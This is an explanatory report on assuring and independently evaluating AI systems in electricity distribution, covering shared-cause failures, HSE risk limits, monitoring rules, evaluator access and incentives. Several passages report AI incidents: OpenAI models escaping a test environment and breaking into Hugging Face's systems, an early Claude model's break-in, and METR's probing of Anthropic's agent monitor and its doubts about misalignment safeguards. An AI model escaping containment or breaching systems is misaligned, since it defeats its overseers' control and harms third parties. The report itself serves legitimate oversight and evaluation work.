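Staff approval is another safeguard. Participants in Ofgem's *AI Reg Lab* (2026), an exercise for energy companies, thought nobody should rely on an AI recommendation for a major investment if they could not explain or challenge it. They also wanted closer oversight of decisions with more at stake. Investment planners have weeks to challenge a recommendation, but a dispatcher in a storm may have seconds, so it seems better to require approval for the few commands that could kill someone than for every command.

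The operator also needs to be able to disconnect the model without asking the vendor, and should test what happens when it does. If a dispatcher cuts the model off after it has opened two of the three switches in a sequence, staff need to know which two it opened and have a safe way to finish.

### When two safeguards share a cause

Suppose that about ten times a year, the model assesses whether to energise a line while a crew is working on it. Each occasion is a demand on the safeguards. The model wrongly sends the command in 1 in 100 demands, and the limiter fails to block 1 in 100 wrong commands. If the failures are independent, both happen in 0.01 × 0.01 of demands, or 1 in 10,000.

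Now suppose that a tenth of each one's failures come from a cause that disables both. The model and the limiter might, for example, use the same list of crew locations, which stops updating when a phone mast fails. The calculation becomes:

- Shared cause: 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001
- Separate failures at the same time: (0.9 × 0.01)² = 0.000081
- Total: 0.001081, or about 1 in 900

Joint failures are now almost 11 times as frequent, and the shared cause accounts for more than 90% of them. Halving the limiter's separate failures would reduce the joint rate only to about 1 in 960, and adding a third safeguard that the same mast failure would also disable would reduce it only to about 1 in 1,000. Halving the shared fraction, from a tenth to a twentieth, would reduce it to about 1 in 1,700.

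Engineers call the shared fraction beta, and IEC 61508 includes a method for estimating it. The tenth used here is only an illustration. The developer should count failures that occur close together as well as those that begin at the same moment. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, quote a nuclear-industry definition that includes faults "within a short time interval" of each other. In a storm, for example, the limiter might lose its crew list at six o'clock and the model might send the wrong command at eight.

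The best way to lower beta is to give the limiter a different source of information. For example, if each crew puts a padlock on the switch before starting work, the switch stays open even when the phone network and the crew list have both failed.

### How much risk is tolerable

The developer can help estimate how often people will be in danger, but it has no special authority to decide how much danger they should accept. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) describes limits on acceptable risk as the outcome of deliberation and negotiation that reflect people's values and what is practicable.

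HSE's guideline for the highest tolerable annual risk of death is 1 in 1,000 for a worker and 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public who bears the risk for society's benefit. HSE regards an annual risk of 1 in a million as broadly acceptable for either. Between these figures, people may tolerate a risk in return for a benefit if those responsible keep it as low as reasonably practicable, which means adding precautions until the cost is grossly out of proportion to the reduction in risk.

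With ten demands a year and a joint failure rate of about 1 in 900, the switching system would send current into an occupied line about once in 90 years. If each failure killed one person on average and 100 line workers shared the risk equally, each worker's risk of death would be about 1 in 9,000 a year. That is well within HSE's limit, but more than twice the total risk of death in British construction in 1999–2000, which was 1 in 21,438. If only 20 of the workers did storm repairs, their risk would be about 1 in 1,800 each.

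A distributor that reduced the risk only to the limit would therefore accept a danger that most employers avoid. HSE says that these limits "rarely bite", because most industries do much better and public concern often determines whether a risk is acceptable before the limits do. Under HSE's separate guideline for disasters, an accident killing 50 or more people should have no more than a 1 in 5,000 chance of happening in a year. That guideline applies directly only to major industrial sites, so a distributor could not simply apply it to a citywide power cut.

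A bias threshold compares groups with each other instead of limiting the risk to each person. Suppose a resident's yearly risk of death from the model's errors is 1 in a million in one district and 1 in 100,000 in another. Both risks are below HSE's limit for the public, but the second is ten times the first. The distributor could satisfy a bias threshold by raising the risk in the safer district to match the other, without helping anyone.

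HSE recognises that an average can hide an unfair risk. In the late 1990s, the public's risk of death from gas was about 1 in 1.5 million a year, but HSE still took action over landlords who skipped safety checks and endangered their tenants. The EU's AI Act doesn't set a maximum gap between groups, so the distributor and its regulator have to choose one. They could require the model to find at least 85% of the damage in every district, so that it can't pass by doing equally badly everywhere, and require each district's detection rate to be within five percentage points of the average, so that no district falls too far behind. They should set both figures before they see the results, or they may be tempted to choose figures that the model already meets.

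### What the developer hands over

An operator can keep a model within its tested conditions only if it knows what those conditions are. The table shows what the developer of the storm-outage model should hand over, with illustrative details. For each item, it also gives the closest request that CISA and its partners advise operators to make of vendors.

| Information | Example | Closest request in the joint guidance |
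|---|---|---|
| Tested conditions | Version 3.2, on this network, in 300 windstorms with gusts of up to 100 km/h; no ice storms | Details of the vendor's tests, including the software versions they depend on |
| Known failure modes | Ranks a district too low when its meters stop reporting | Notice of any sign that the AI can give improper advice or act inappropriately |
| Error rates by group | Share of damage missed in each district, with the number of cases | None |
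| Data needs | Hourly weather feed; at least 70% of meters reporting in every district | A policy on where the operator's data goes and how the vendor stores and encrypts it |
| Update policy | Thirty days' notice; no updates during storms; previous version kept available | A list of software components and the source of each AI model |

The guidance leaves out fairness, so the distributor itself has to add error rates by group to the contract. The agencies also advise operators to ask whether the product can run on their own premises without a constant internet connection, which matters for a model that has to work in storms. If the vendor hosts the model in the cloud, the contract should state who responds to incidents and whether the operator may audit the service. The guidance is voluntary, and a small distributor may lack the bargaining power to get all of these terms.

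### What reopens the assessment

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) describes a safety case as a document that runs from the start of development until decommissioning. Hawkins likewise expects the operator to watch for evidence against the case throughout the system's life, including problems reported by suppliers or users of similar systems.

A new version of the model requires reassessing every claim about its outputs. A new site requires tests on local storms and a check of the local map. A new data source can change the model's behaviour even if the model stays the same. For example, a new brand of meter may not send a last message before it loses power. Drift alarms and incidents also trigger reassessment, and so should near misses, such as a dangerous command that the limiter blocked.

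Lee and colleagues point out that the company behind a rented language model may change it without giving the customer any control or even notice. A distributor with a repair assistant could ask for a fixed version in its contract. It could also run the same set of test storms every week and investigate any shift in the results larger than their usual random variation.

When something reopens the case, Hawkins advises the operator to trace which claims it affects and what else depends on them. Meanwhile, the operator may need to restrict the system or stop using it. If staff decide the case still holds, they should write down why and have someone review that decision. Monitoring can start this process automatically. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026) describes SMIRK, an automotive system whose safety case includes a monitor for inputs unlike its training data.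 But Gohar and colleagues warn that automatic systems respond only to triggers specified beforehand, so the distributor should also review the whole case at regular intervals.

### A monitoring rule

CISA and its partners suggest statistical process control, which raises an alarm when a measurement leaves its usual range. Suppose the corrected storm-outage model missed an average of 10% of the damage in past storms, and that this figure had a standard deviation of 4 percentage points from storm to storm. After each new storm, staff compare the predictions with completed repairs. The distributor changes to its fallback if the model misses either:

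- more than 22% of the damage in one storm, which is three standard deviations above the average, or
- more than 18% in two of any three consecutive storms, which is two standard deviations above it.

If the results roughly follow a normal distribution and there are ten storms a year, this rule would cause a false alarm about once in 40 years. If the average miss rate rose to 18%, the rule would catch the change within three storms about 60% of the time and within six storms almost 90% of the time. Because the standard deviation comes from whole storms, it already allows for errors that cluster within a storm.

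The rule would probably be slow to detect a problem in one district. If 75% of the damage in the tenth district, which has 8% of the total, were missed again, the overall miss rate would rise only from 10% to about 15%, below both limits. The distributor therefore needs to check each district separately, and should combine data from several storms so that each check includes enough faults.

For the switches, it can count the commands that the limiter blocks. With ten demands a year and a failure rate of 1 in 100, the limiter should block a dangerous command about once in ten years. At that rate, two blocks in one year would happen by chance less than 0.5% of the time, so they would justify immediately suspending the model's control of the switches.

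### Approving updates in advance

Requiring a full reassessment for every update would discourage the developer from fixing faults. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a way to avoid this problem for medical devices that use AI. Under its *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a manufacturer can include a plan for future changes in its original application. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application for each one.

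In an earlier text, FDA (2024), the plan has three parts: a detailed description of the changes, the method for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2024) summarises a related draft for medical devices in general, under which manufacturers would justify each change and set in advance the criteria for validating it.

No regulator has to approve the storm-outage model's updates in this way, but the distributor could put a similar plan in its contract. The plan might let the developer retrain the model each spring on the previous year's storms. When tested on storms held out of training, each new version would have to find at least 85% of the damage in every district and miss no more live lines than the version the distributor first approved. Extending the model to ice storms or adding a new meter feed would fall outside the plan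 and require reassessment.

The comparison with the first approved version is important because, if each update only had to come within one percentage point of the one before, ten updates could lower the model's accuracy by ten points without any failing. A distributor that rents a language model can follow such a plan only if the provider keeps the old version running until the new one has passed.

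## What an independent evaluator examines

The developer and the distributor could do everything described so far on their own, but both want the model to go into service, and each holds only part of the evidence. An independent evaluator can combine that evidence if it asks for the right material and both parties provide it. The best-documented evaluations took place at AI companies, a hospital and a state benefits agency, so a distributor has to judge how far their lessons apply to its own network.

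### From boundary to report

Kalkar and colleagues, who surveyed the state laws on verification organisations, also propose an evaluation procedure that borrows ideas from fields such as finance and public health.

The evaluator first sets the evaluation boundary, which is the version, use, setting and conditions its finding will apply to. For the storm-outage model, the boundary might be version 3.2, ranking repairs on this distributor's network, in windstorms with gusts of up to 100 km/h, with a dispatcher who can change the order. The evaluator also lists what it leaves out, such as ice storms. Kalkar and colleagues want each finding to cover a particular service rather than a developer or brand. A supplier then could not use a good result for version 3.2 to sell version 4, or to reassure a distributor in another region.

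A developer might try to limit the evaluation boundary to what the model does well. Excluding districts with old meters, for example, might remove the tenth district from the evaluation. The evaluator can guard against this by comparing the boundary with the hazard list and explaining why any serious hazard falls outside it.

Next, the evaluator records a plan before testing anything. The plan covers the question, the methods, the people affected and the evidence needed to reach a conclusion, and any later change needs a written reason. Suppose a model should fail, but there are five reasonable ways to test it, each with an independent 30% chance of passing it by luck. An evaluator who can choose which test to report after seeing the results has an 83% chance (1 − 0.7^5) of having at least one pass to report. Evaluators should still follow up surprises, but Kalkar and colleagues ask them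 to report those findings separately from the planned tests.

The plan also sets out what access the evaluator needs and for how long. A company that objects to a request has to offer an alternative. For instance, the distributor might offer outage times by street instead of customers' addresses. If the two sides cannot agree, an arbitration authority decides. A distributor that hires an evaluator privately would have to name an arbitrator in the contract.

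After the tests, the evaluator describes each serious problem and the evidence that would show the company had fixed it. The company can then make corrections or dispute the finding. For example, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, reviewed the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on models automating AI research and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). Anthropic then planned changes to the report. METR published its original review, an updated one, and an account of the differences, so readers could see what the company's response had changed.

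A retest should cover more than the original problem. If the developer retrains the storm-outage model to find more damage in the tenth district, the evaluator should retest that district and the other nine, because the change may have made the model worse there. The evaluator should use data from storms the developer has not seen, since a developer that knew the failed cases could adjust the model to pass only those.

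The final report links each conclusion to its evidence and lists the untested conditions. Any unresolved dispute between the two sides stays in the record.

### When the evidence is insufficient

An evaluator that can only pass or fail a model will sometimes have to guess. Suppose a distributor requires the model to find at least 85% of the damage in every district, but its records for one district contain only 12 damaged sections. The model found 11 of them, or 92%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 65% to 99%, so the evaluator cannot tell whether the model's true rate meets the requirement. At the same 92% rate, the evaluator would need about 100 damaged sections to raise the lower end of the interval to 85%, and more if most of them came from the same storm.

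Kalkar and colleagues want "insufficient evidence" to be a valid result, provided that the evaluator explains what it could not assess and why. This is because counting missing evidence as a pass would reward companies for withholding records, while counting it as a failure would be unfair when the records never existed.

A finding of "insufficient evidence" removes the reward for withholding records only if it has consequences. If the distributor would use the model anyway, a developer that expected to fail would much prefer this finding to a failing one. The distributor should treat it as a reason not to use the model for that purpose yet, and let the developer supply the missing records later.

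State auditors in Michigan found that evidence was missing at the agency that pays unemployment benefits. In October 2013 the agency introduced MiDAS, a system that automatically checked claims for fraud. The Auditor General later reviewed more than 22,000 fraud determinations and found that 93% did not involve fraud, according to *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (2026). A class action on behalf of about 3,000 claimants settled in 2024 for $20 million.

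The auditors could measure the errors in that review because they had the case records. Later audits were harder. Kalkar and colleagues, citing work by Escher, Banovic and Green, report that the agency relied on developers at its supplier, FAST Enterprises, to answer requests for data. When the Auditor General asked for data, the agency failed to provide credible, complete and timely data.

Julia Dale, director of the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, accused the auditors in January 2023 of changing the scope of their audit, penalising the agency for data it was still working through, and giving no credit for fixes it had already made, WKAR (2023) reported. A plan recorded in advance would have made it much easier to see whether the scope had changed. In its press release *audit of unemployment claims processing ignores context* (2023), the agency also promised that its new $78 million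 system would give it easier access to its own data, which suggests that access under the old system was a real problem.

An electricity distributor could easily end up in the same position if its supplier hosts the storm-outage model and keeps the records of past rankings. The distributor can prevent this when it signs the contract, by requiring the supplier to give an evaluator specified records within a set number of days.

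### What each form of access can reveal

Debates about access usually start from *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, by Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024). An evaluator with black-box access can only send a model inputs and look at its outputs, so it finds failures only among the inputs it tries and has little to help it work out why they happened. An evaluator with white-box access can also examine the model's internal values and calculations, which makes it easier to search for inputs that cause harm, and can retrain a copy to see whether the model has hidden abilities. Casper and colleagues argue that evaluators also need access to material outside the model, such as training data, documentation and the developer's own test results.

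*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) builds on this argument. It argues that evaluators limited to queries cannot rigorously assess many safety properties, even if they fully control the design of the tests. The paper also describes AEF-1, a standard for independent evaluations. Under this standard, evaluators must at least be able to make open-ended queries, and ideally they would also have access to the model's internals. They also need enough time and computing power, and freedom to choose their methods and present their results.

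The table applies the main forms of access to the storm-outage model, with illustrative findings.

| Access | What an evaluator might find | What it still would not know |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | A district drops down the ranking when its meters stop reporting | Why this happens, or what happens in cases it did not try |
| Model internals | The model has no threshold for gusts above 97 km/h | Whether the data behind the thresholds was accurate |
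| Training and test records | The model learned from residents' reports and saw no ice storms | How many faults residents did not report |
| Staff interviews | Nobody is responsible for correcting the network map | How often errors in the map delay a repair |
| Operator's logs | Crews reach the tenth district late, and dispatchers often ignore its warnings | Whether better predictions would have changed the dispatchers' decisions |

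The bias between Hillside and Riverside would be hard to find with the first two forms of access, because the model predicts residents' reports accurately. The evaluator would need the training records to learn that the model was trained on reports, and the operator's repair records to measure how many faults the model missed.

The argument for access to internals is strongest for large language models, because they accept an almost unlimited range of inputs. A typical outage model is small and takes a fixed set of measurements, so an evaluator could run millions of queries overnight. For such a model, a distributor with limited bargaining power should probably ask for the records before asking for access to internals.

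Both the evaluator's access and the difficulty of the tasks can limit an evaluation, even of a frontier model. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 through an online interface before its release, using 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. METR wanted to set an upper limit on the model's abilities, but the model did too well for the tasks to establish one, so METR had to rely on trends from earlier models and a small amount of extra information from Anthropic. Harder tasks would have helped, and deeper access might have too.

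### The Epic sepsis model

The strongest evidence for checking a supplier's claims against the operator's records comes from health care. Epic Systems, a US company that sells patient-record software, supplied hundreds of hospitals with a model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic developed the model using about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems, and there was little published evidence of how well it worked elsewhere.

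*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles et al., 2021) compared the scores from Epic's sepsis model with what happened to 27,697 patients during 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital. It measured accuracy as the chance that a patient who develops sepsis gets a higher score than one who doesn't. Random scores would achieve 0.5 and a perfect model 1. Epic had reported between 0.76 and 0.83, but the study found 0.63.

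Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays. At an alert threshold within Epic's recommended range, the model missed 1,709 of these cases, or 67%. It gave alerts in 6,971 stays, 18% of the total, but only 843 of those patients had sepsis, so doctors would have had to examine about eight patients for each case they found. Because doctors recognise many cases without help, the researchers also counted the sepsis cases in which the model gave an alert and the patient had not received antibiotics in time. There were 183, or 7% of all sepsis cases.

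The timing of the scores probably explains much of the gap between the two accuracy figures. When Wong and colleagues included scores from up to three hours after doctors had recognised the sepsis, accuracy rose to 0.80. By then the doctors' own orders are in the patient's record, so the model can score well without giving them new information. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) found the same effect in a later group of patients at the hospital. Accuracy was 0.62 for scores recorded before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and fell to roughly chance when the study excluded scores from after doctors had begun to act. An outage model could pass a flawed test in the same way if its inputs included the time a dispatcher sent a crew.

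Epic replied in 2021 that the researchers had used a hypothetical approach and had not done the tuning that hospitals need to do before using the model. It also said that the researchers' threshold was low and that a higher one would suit many staff better. A higher threshold would have reduced the false alarms, but the model would then have missed more than 67% of cases, and the figure of 0.63 does not depend on the threshold. Epic's point about tuning is stronger, because adapting the model to local patients might well have improved it, but a hospital would have to test the model on its own patients to find out.

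Epic overhauled the model in 2022, according to STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms*. The company changed its definition of when sepsis begins, made the model less dependent on doctors' orders for antibiotics, and recommended training it on each hospital's own data before use. The 2021 result therefore applies only to the original version, and a hospital that uses the new one needs a new test.

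The original model was also of some use despite its low accuracy. In a randomised trial of about 600 patients in a Cleveland emergency department (Tarabichi, Cheng and colleagues, 2022), patients typically received antibiotics 2.3 hours after arriving when staff saw the model's warnings, compared with 3.0 hours when staff did not. Unlike the accuracy figures, the trial measured the combined effect of the warnings and the staff's response to them.

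Wong and colleagues did not work for the developer, but they worked at the university that ran the hospital, so they were not fully independent. Their position probably helped, because it gave them access to both the model's scores and the patients' records. An evaluator from outside both organisations would have had to negotiate for each.

### Assurance levels and the Carnegie Mellon prototype

A buyer who reads that a model was "independently evaluated" needs to know how much the evaluator could check. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels to make this clear. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them, and their conclusions mainly cover one system. Higher levels require more access to non-public information and a wider look at the company, including its security and how it makes decisions. Only at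 level 4 could auditors rule out that the company had deceived them about something important.

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues placed the best existing audits at level 1, which they recommend as a baseline for frontier AI. They want the most advanced developers to reach level 2 soon, and consider levels 3 and 4 not yet feasible. Many of the researchers work for organisations that evaluate AI or promote evaluation, so they have an interest in demand for audits, but they are frank about how little current audits can guarantee.

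If no audit can yet rule out deception, evidence that the developer does not control is especially valuable. The distributor's repair records are such evidence. An evaluator could use them to check the developer's claims about the storm-outage model without relying on the developer's test results.

Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, offer something closer to a working procedure. Their prototype, from Carnegie Mellon University, has four parts:

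- a table of who is responsible for what at each stage of the system's life
- interview questions for each group, from the organisation's leaders to the people the system affects
- a grid for rating the system, and the way people built it, against good practice
- a template for the report, including recommended improvements

The researchers tried the prototype on two systems, one that tags business documents at a large private company and one that helps a public agency allocate housing assistance. They also interviewed six experts. They concluded that the prototype was usable in both settings and could find problems specific to each system. This is early evidence, as they acknowledge. They tested their own method on only two systems, which is not enough to show whether other evaluators would reach the same findings or whether the findings lead to better systems.

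The prototype's main advantage for infrastructure is that it covers responsibilities as well as test results. An evaluator filling in the first table for the storm-outage model would notice if nobody was responsible for correcting the network map. Kim and colleagues also intend evaluators to work with a team throughout development and suggest improvements. That should help them find problems while they are still easy to fix, but an evaluator who has advised on a design may be slow to criticise it later. A distributor could avoid this by using a different evaluator for the final assessment.

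### Evaluators inside the company

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes a more intensive arrangement, in which evaluators get access to a developer's systems, staff and documents much as employees do, usually in its offices. Inspectors already work on site in nuclear power, banking and meat production. AI companies had tried the idea only twice at the time of the paper.

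The first trial took place at Anthropic in March 2026. One METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that monitors the company's own AI agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. In the second, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI in July and August. They investigated how OpenAI's models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This trial showed that working in a company's offices does not guarantee access to the most important evidence. The investigators could not question the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data, and they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

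Anthropic has since begun a longer arrangement with METR, which it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices, using its equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

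Charnock and colleagues want the assessments to run continuously, with a detailed public report at least every quarter. They also want developers to give evaluators any further information they request, unless the developer has a specific reason to refuse and explains it to them. A small supplier of outage forecasts could hardly host a permanent team. It might be more proportionate for the evaluator to spend a week with the supplier's engineers, then watch how dispatchers in the distributor's control room use the ranking during a storm.

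Preparing for an outside evaluator can also reveal problems. Anthropic's first search missed the break-in by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, but the company discovered it after gathering records requested by METR, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found no other case as serious.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

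A company can reach a reasonable conclusion without having good evidence for it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) assessed the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models, meaning models that pursue aims their developers did not intend. Anthropic concluded that the risk was low, using an argument that resembles an assurance case. Its eight main claims include that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and that the analysis of possible threats is sufficient.

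Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that argument for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of its safeguards or training methods. They thought the evidence fell far short of ruling out misalignment with confidence, and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

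The reason a risk is low matters for decisions about later models. If safeguards keep the risk low, it may stay low when a more capable model arrives, but if it is low because the current model has limited abilities, it could rise with the next one. Similarly, the distributor's switching model might have a clean record because its limiter works, or because it has run only in moderate storms. An evaluator that reported only "low risk" would not tell the distributor whether the model is safe to use in a hurricane.

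Jurkovic and colleagues also saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, which led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A careful outsider who read only the public version would probably have been too confident in that monitoring. But their review was fairly light. It relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report, so it assessed the company's argument and did not test its models.

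METR had much more access for a second review, published in November, of the report's section on automated AI research. The *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agrees that catastrophic risk was low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A distributor should therefore ask an evaluator about warning thresholds as well as the overall conclusion, since a threshold is useful only if someone notices when the model crosses it.

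### Protecting secrets

Developers worry that evaluators will expose trade secrets, and operators worry that evaluators will leak details that could help an attacker. An evaluator of the storm-outage model might learn which substation supplies a hospital and which phone mast carries the meter readings for a whole district. Evaluators are also targets. In 2026 attackers stole a key from METR and used it to run up charges on public AI models. Others later probed METR's systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection METR had exposed by mistake. METR (2026) believes they obtained no sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security.

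One way to protect sensitive material is to keep it on site and have evaluators work there, on the developer's or operator's equipment, under rules about what they may copy or take away. Charnock and colleagues point out that this allows stronger physical security than remote access, although evaluators on site may come across secrets unrelated to their work. They suggest supervising the evaluators, keeping them away from unrelated operations, vetting them and restricting when they can move to a competitor. However, an engineer may be less willing to admit a problem while a manager is supervising the conversation, so interviews should probably take place in private.

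Brundage and colleagues would let a company show its most sensitive information to only a few members of the evaluation team. They also suggest using AI to summarise material that is too sensitive to share, but the evaluator would have to check that the summary left out nothing important. Kalkar and colleagues want an oversight body to check evaluators' security and withdraw the designation of any that mishandle secrets. They also say confidentiality rules should not let a company withhold evidence the evaluation needs or suppress an important finding.

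They would also give different readers different versions of the results. The table adapts their proposal to the storm-outage model.

| Reader | What they receive | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Findings about its model, without the distributor's confidential data | The model ranks a district too low when its meters stop reporting |
| Distributor | Findings about the model on its network, without the developer's trade secrets | One phone mast carries all the meter readings from the tenth district |
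| Oversight body, and a regulator or court if the company has to take corrective action | The full report and record | The test data, the results and any dispute over them |
| Standards bodies and policymakers | Anonymous patterns from many evaluations | Outage models often treat silent meters as a sign of no damage |
| Public | The boundary, overall result and limitations | Version 3.2 met the accuracy requirement in nine of ten districts |

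Readers of the public version still have to trust that the missing details do not change the conclusion. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions except where the text notes it. In the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by contrast, METR could share its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster.

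That may be a legitimate reason, but it leaves outsiders unable to check METR's reasoning. METR had at least secured the right to disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on that material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Charnock and colleagues would go further by giving the developer only a narrow right to redact sensitive information, so that it could not remove a finding just because it was unfavourable. Under that rule, the distributor could redact the phone mast's location from the public report, but not the finding that the model overlooks a district when its meters stop reporting.

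## Who chooses and pays the evaluator, and whether trust follows

METR could disclose what Anthropic had redacted only because it had negotiated that right with the company it was examining. Most outside evaluations of AI depend on similar agreements. The developer picks the evaluator, sets the terms and decides whether to invite it back, so an evaluator that wants more work has a reason to be lenient even if nobody asks it to be.

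The conflict of interest is worse when companies can shop around for an evaluator. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid rating agencies to grade the securities the banks were selling, and a bank that didn't get the top grade from one agency could try another. The agencies gave top grades to securities backed by risky mortgages, and investors relied on those grades until the housing market collapsed. Kalkar and colleagues use this history as a warning for AI.

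The timing of the evaluation also matters. A distributor that hires an evaluator before buying a model wants to know about the model's faults, so its interests are closer to those of its customers. Once it has bought the model and must defend the purchase to its regulator, it would prefer a favourable report, as the developer does. A distributor should therefore commission the evaluation before it signs the contract.

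### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on whether changing these incentives works comes from pollution control in India. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment with Gujarat's state environmental regulator, which they report in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

Since 1996, Gujarat had required plants with high pollution potential to hire a private auditor, who visited three times a year, measured emissions and reported to the regulator. As safeguards, auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for false reports. But plants and auditors told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees (about $200 to $300). Sampling and analysis at a typical textile plant would have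 cost about 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were probably not measuring anything.

The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. The researchers randomly chose about half of them for a new system with four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per plant, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
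- Engineering colleges rechecked a random 20% of the readings without warning, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the rechecks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

The researchers also had the colleges recheck a sample of plants under the old system, where the auditors did not expect it. Auditors had reported 7% of these plants as above the legal limit for particulates, an air pollutant, but the rechecks found 59% above it. Auditors had reported 73% of the plants at between 75% and 100% of the limit, a range where a plant looks compliant without looking suspiciously clean. The rechecks found only 19% in that range.

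Across all the pollutants, about 29% of readings under the old system falsely showed compliance. The new system cut this by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some false reporting remained under the new system. Auditors reported 39% of plants as just below the particulate limit, compared with 14% in the rechecks.

In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once, and these same firms reported more pollution where the new rules applied. The result therefore does not seem to be explained by better auditors joining the new system.

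Plants under the new system also polluted less than those under the old one, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this pattern to the regulator's penalties. The regulator threatened closure or ordered the power cut off in more than 70% of cases where a plant exceeded a limit more than tenfold, but in fewer than 10% of cases where the excess was under 50%. The size of the average reduction also depends on a few plants with very high readings, and it shrank to 0.11 standard deviations when the researchers capped the top 1% of readings.

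Because the experiment tested the four changes as a package, it cannot show how much each one contributed. The pollution that auditors reported under the new system jumped at the start of the second year, when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that pay may have mattered. Duflo and colleagues think the parts support each other. With a higher fee alone, auditors could keep the money and still report whatever the plant wanted, while with rechecks alone, they would still need a reputation for leniency to be rehired.

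They tentatively estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and produced $7,300 in benefits. They caution that two years may be too short to see problems such as collusion between auditors and recheckers. According to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, Gujarat adopted random assignment across the state in 2015, using software that leaves neither auditors nor officials any choice. The four researchers belong to J-PAL, a research network, so its account is not an outside assessment of how the reform has worked since.

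### Rechecking an AI evaluation

A pollution reading is a single number that somebody else can measure again with the same equipment. An evaluation of the storm-outage model contains a few such numbers and many judgements. A second evaluator can easily rerun the model on the same storms and recalculate the share of damage it found in each district. It is much harder to check whether the first evaluator missed a hazard, or was right to call a problem minor, because competent people could reasonably disagree.

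Rechecks also deter cheating less when each evaluator produces few reports. If an evaluator falsifies k findings and each has an independent 20% chance of being rechecked, the chance that at least one is rechecked is 1 − 0.8^k. That chance is 99% for a pollution auditor who invents readings on 20 visits, but only 20% for an evaluator who misreports one district. Replaying a storm on a computer costs much less than visiting a factory, so a regulator could recheck every numerical result and use random checks only for interviews and site visits.

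Gujarat's accuracy bonus would be hard to copy because the recheck there came close to measuring the truth, while a recheck of a judgement about hazards would be only a second opinion. Evaluators paid to agree with that opinion would have a reason to report what others report and leave out an unusual failure that only they had noticed. A bonus for each failure found would be no better, because it would encourage evaluators to exaggerate. Kalkar and colleagues reject both that bonus and payment for favourable results. They would pay for completed stages of work, provided the evaluator followed its plan.

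Gujarat also had dozens of certified firms that could do the audits, and the reports went to a regulator with a record of punishing serious violations. AI evaluation mostly lacks both. Random assignment achieves little if only two or three organisations can do the work, and a developer has less reason to fix a problem if the report goes only to its customer.

A low price is a warning sign here too. If an evaluator offers to test the storm-outage model for less than the planned tests would cost, the distributor should ask which tests the evaluator intends to leave out.

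### Working models of independence

Other industries accept different degrees of separation between assessor and developer. IEC 61508, the standard that defines safety integrity levels (SILs), sets the minimum separation for whoever assesses a safety system. SIL 1 requires only a separate person, SIL 2 a separate person or department, SIL 3 a separate department or organisation, and SIL 4 a separate organisation. Where the standard gives a choice, new or complex technology is a reason to take the stricter option, and a learned model would usually be both. But the developer can still select and pay the separate organisation.

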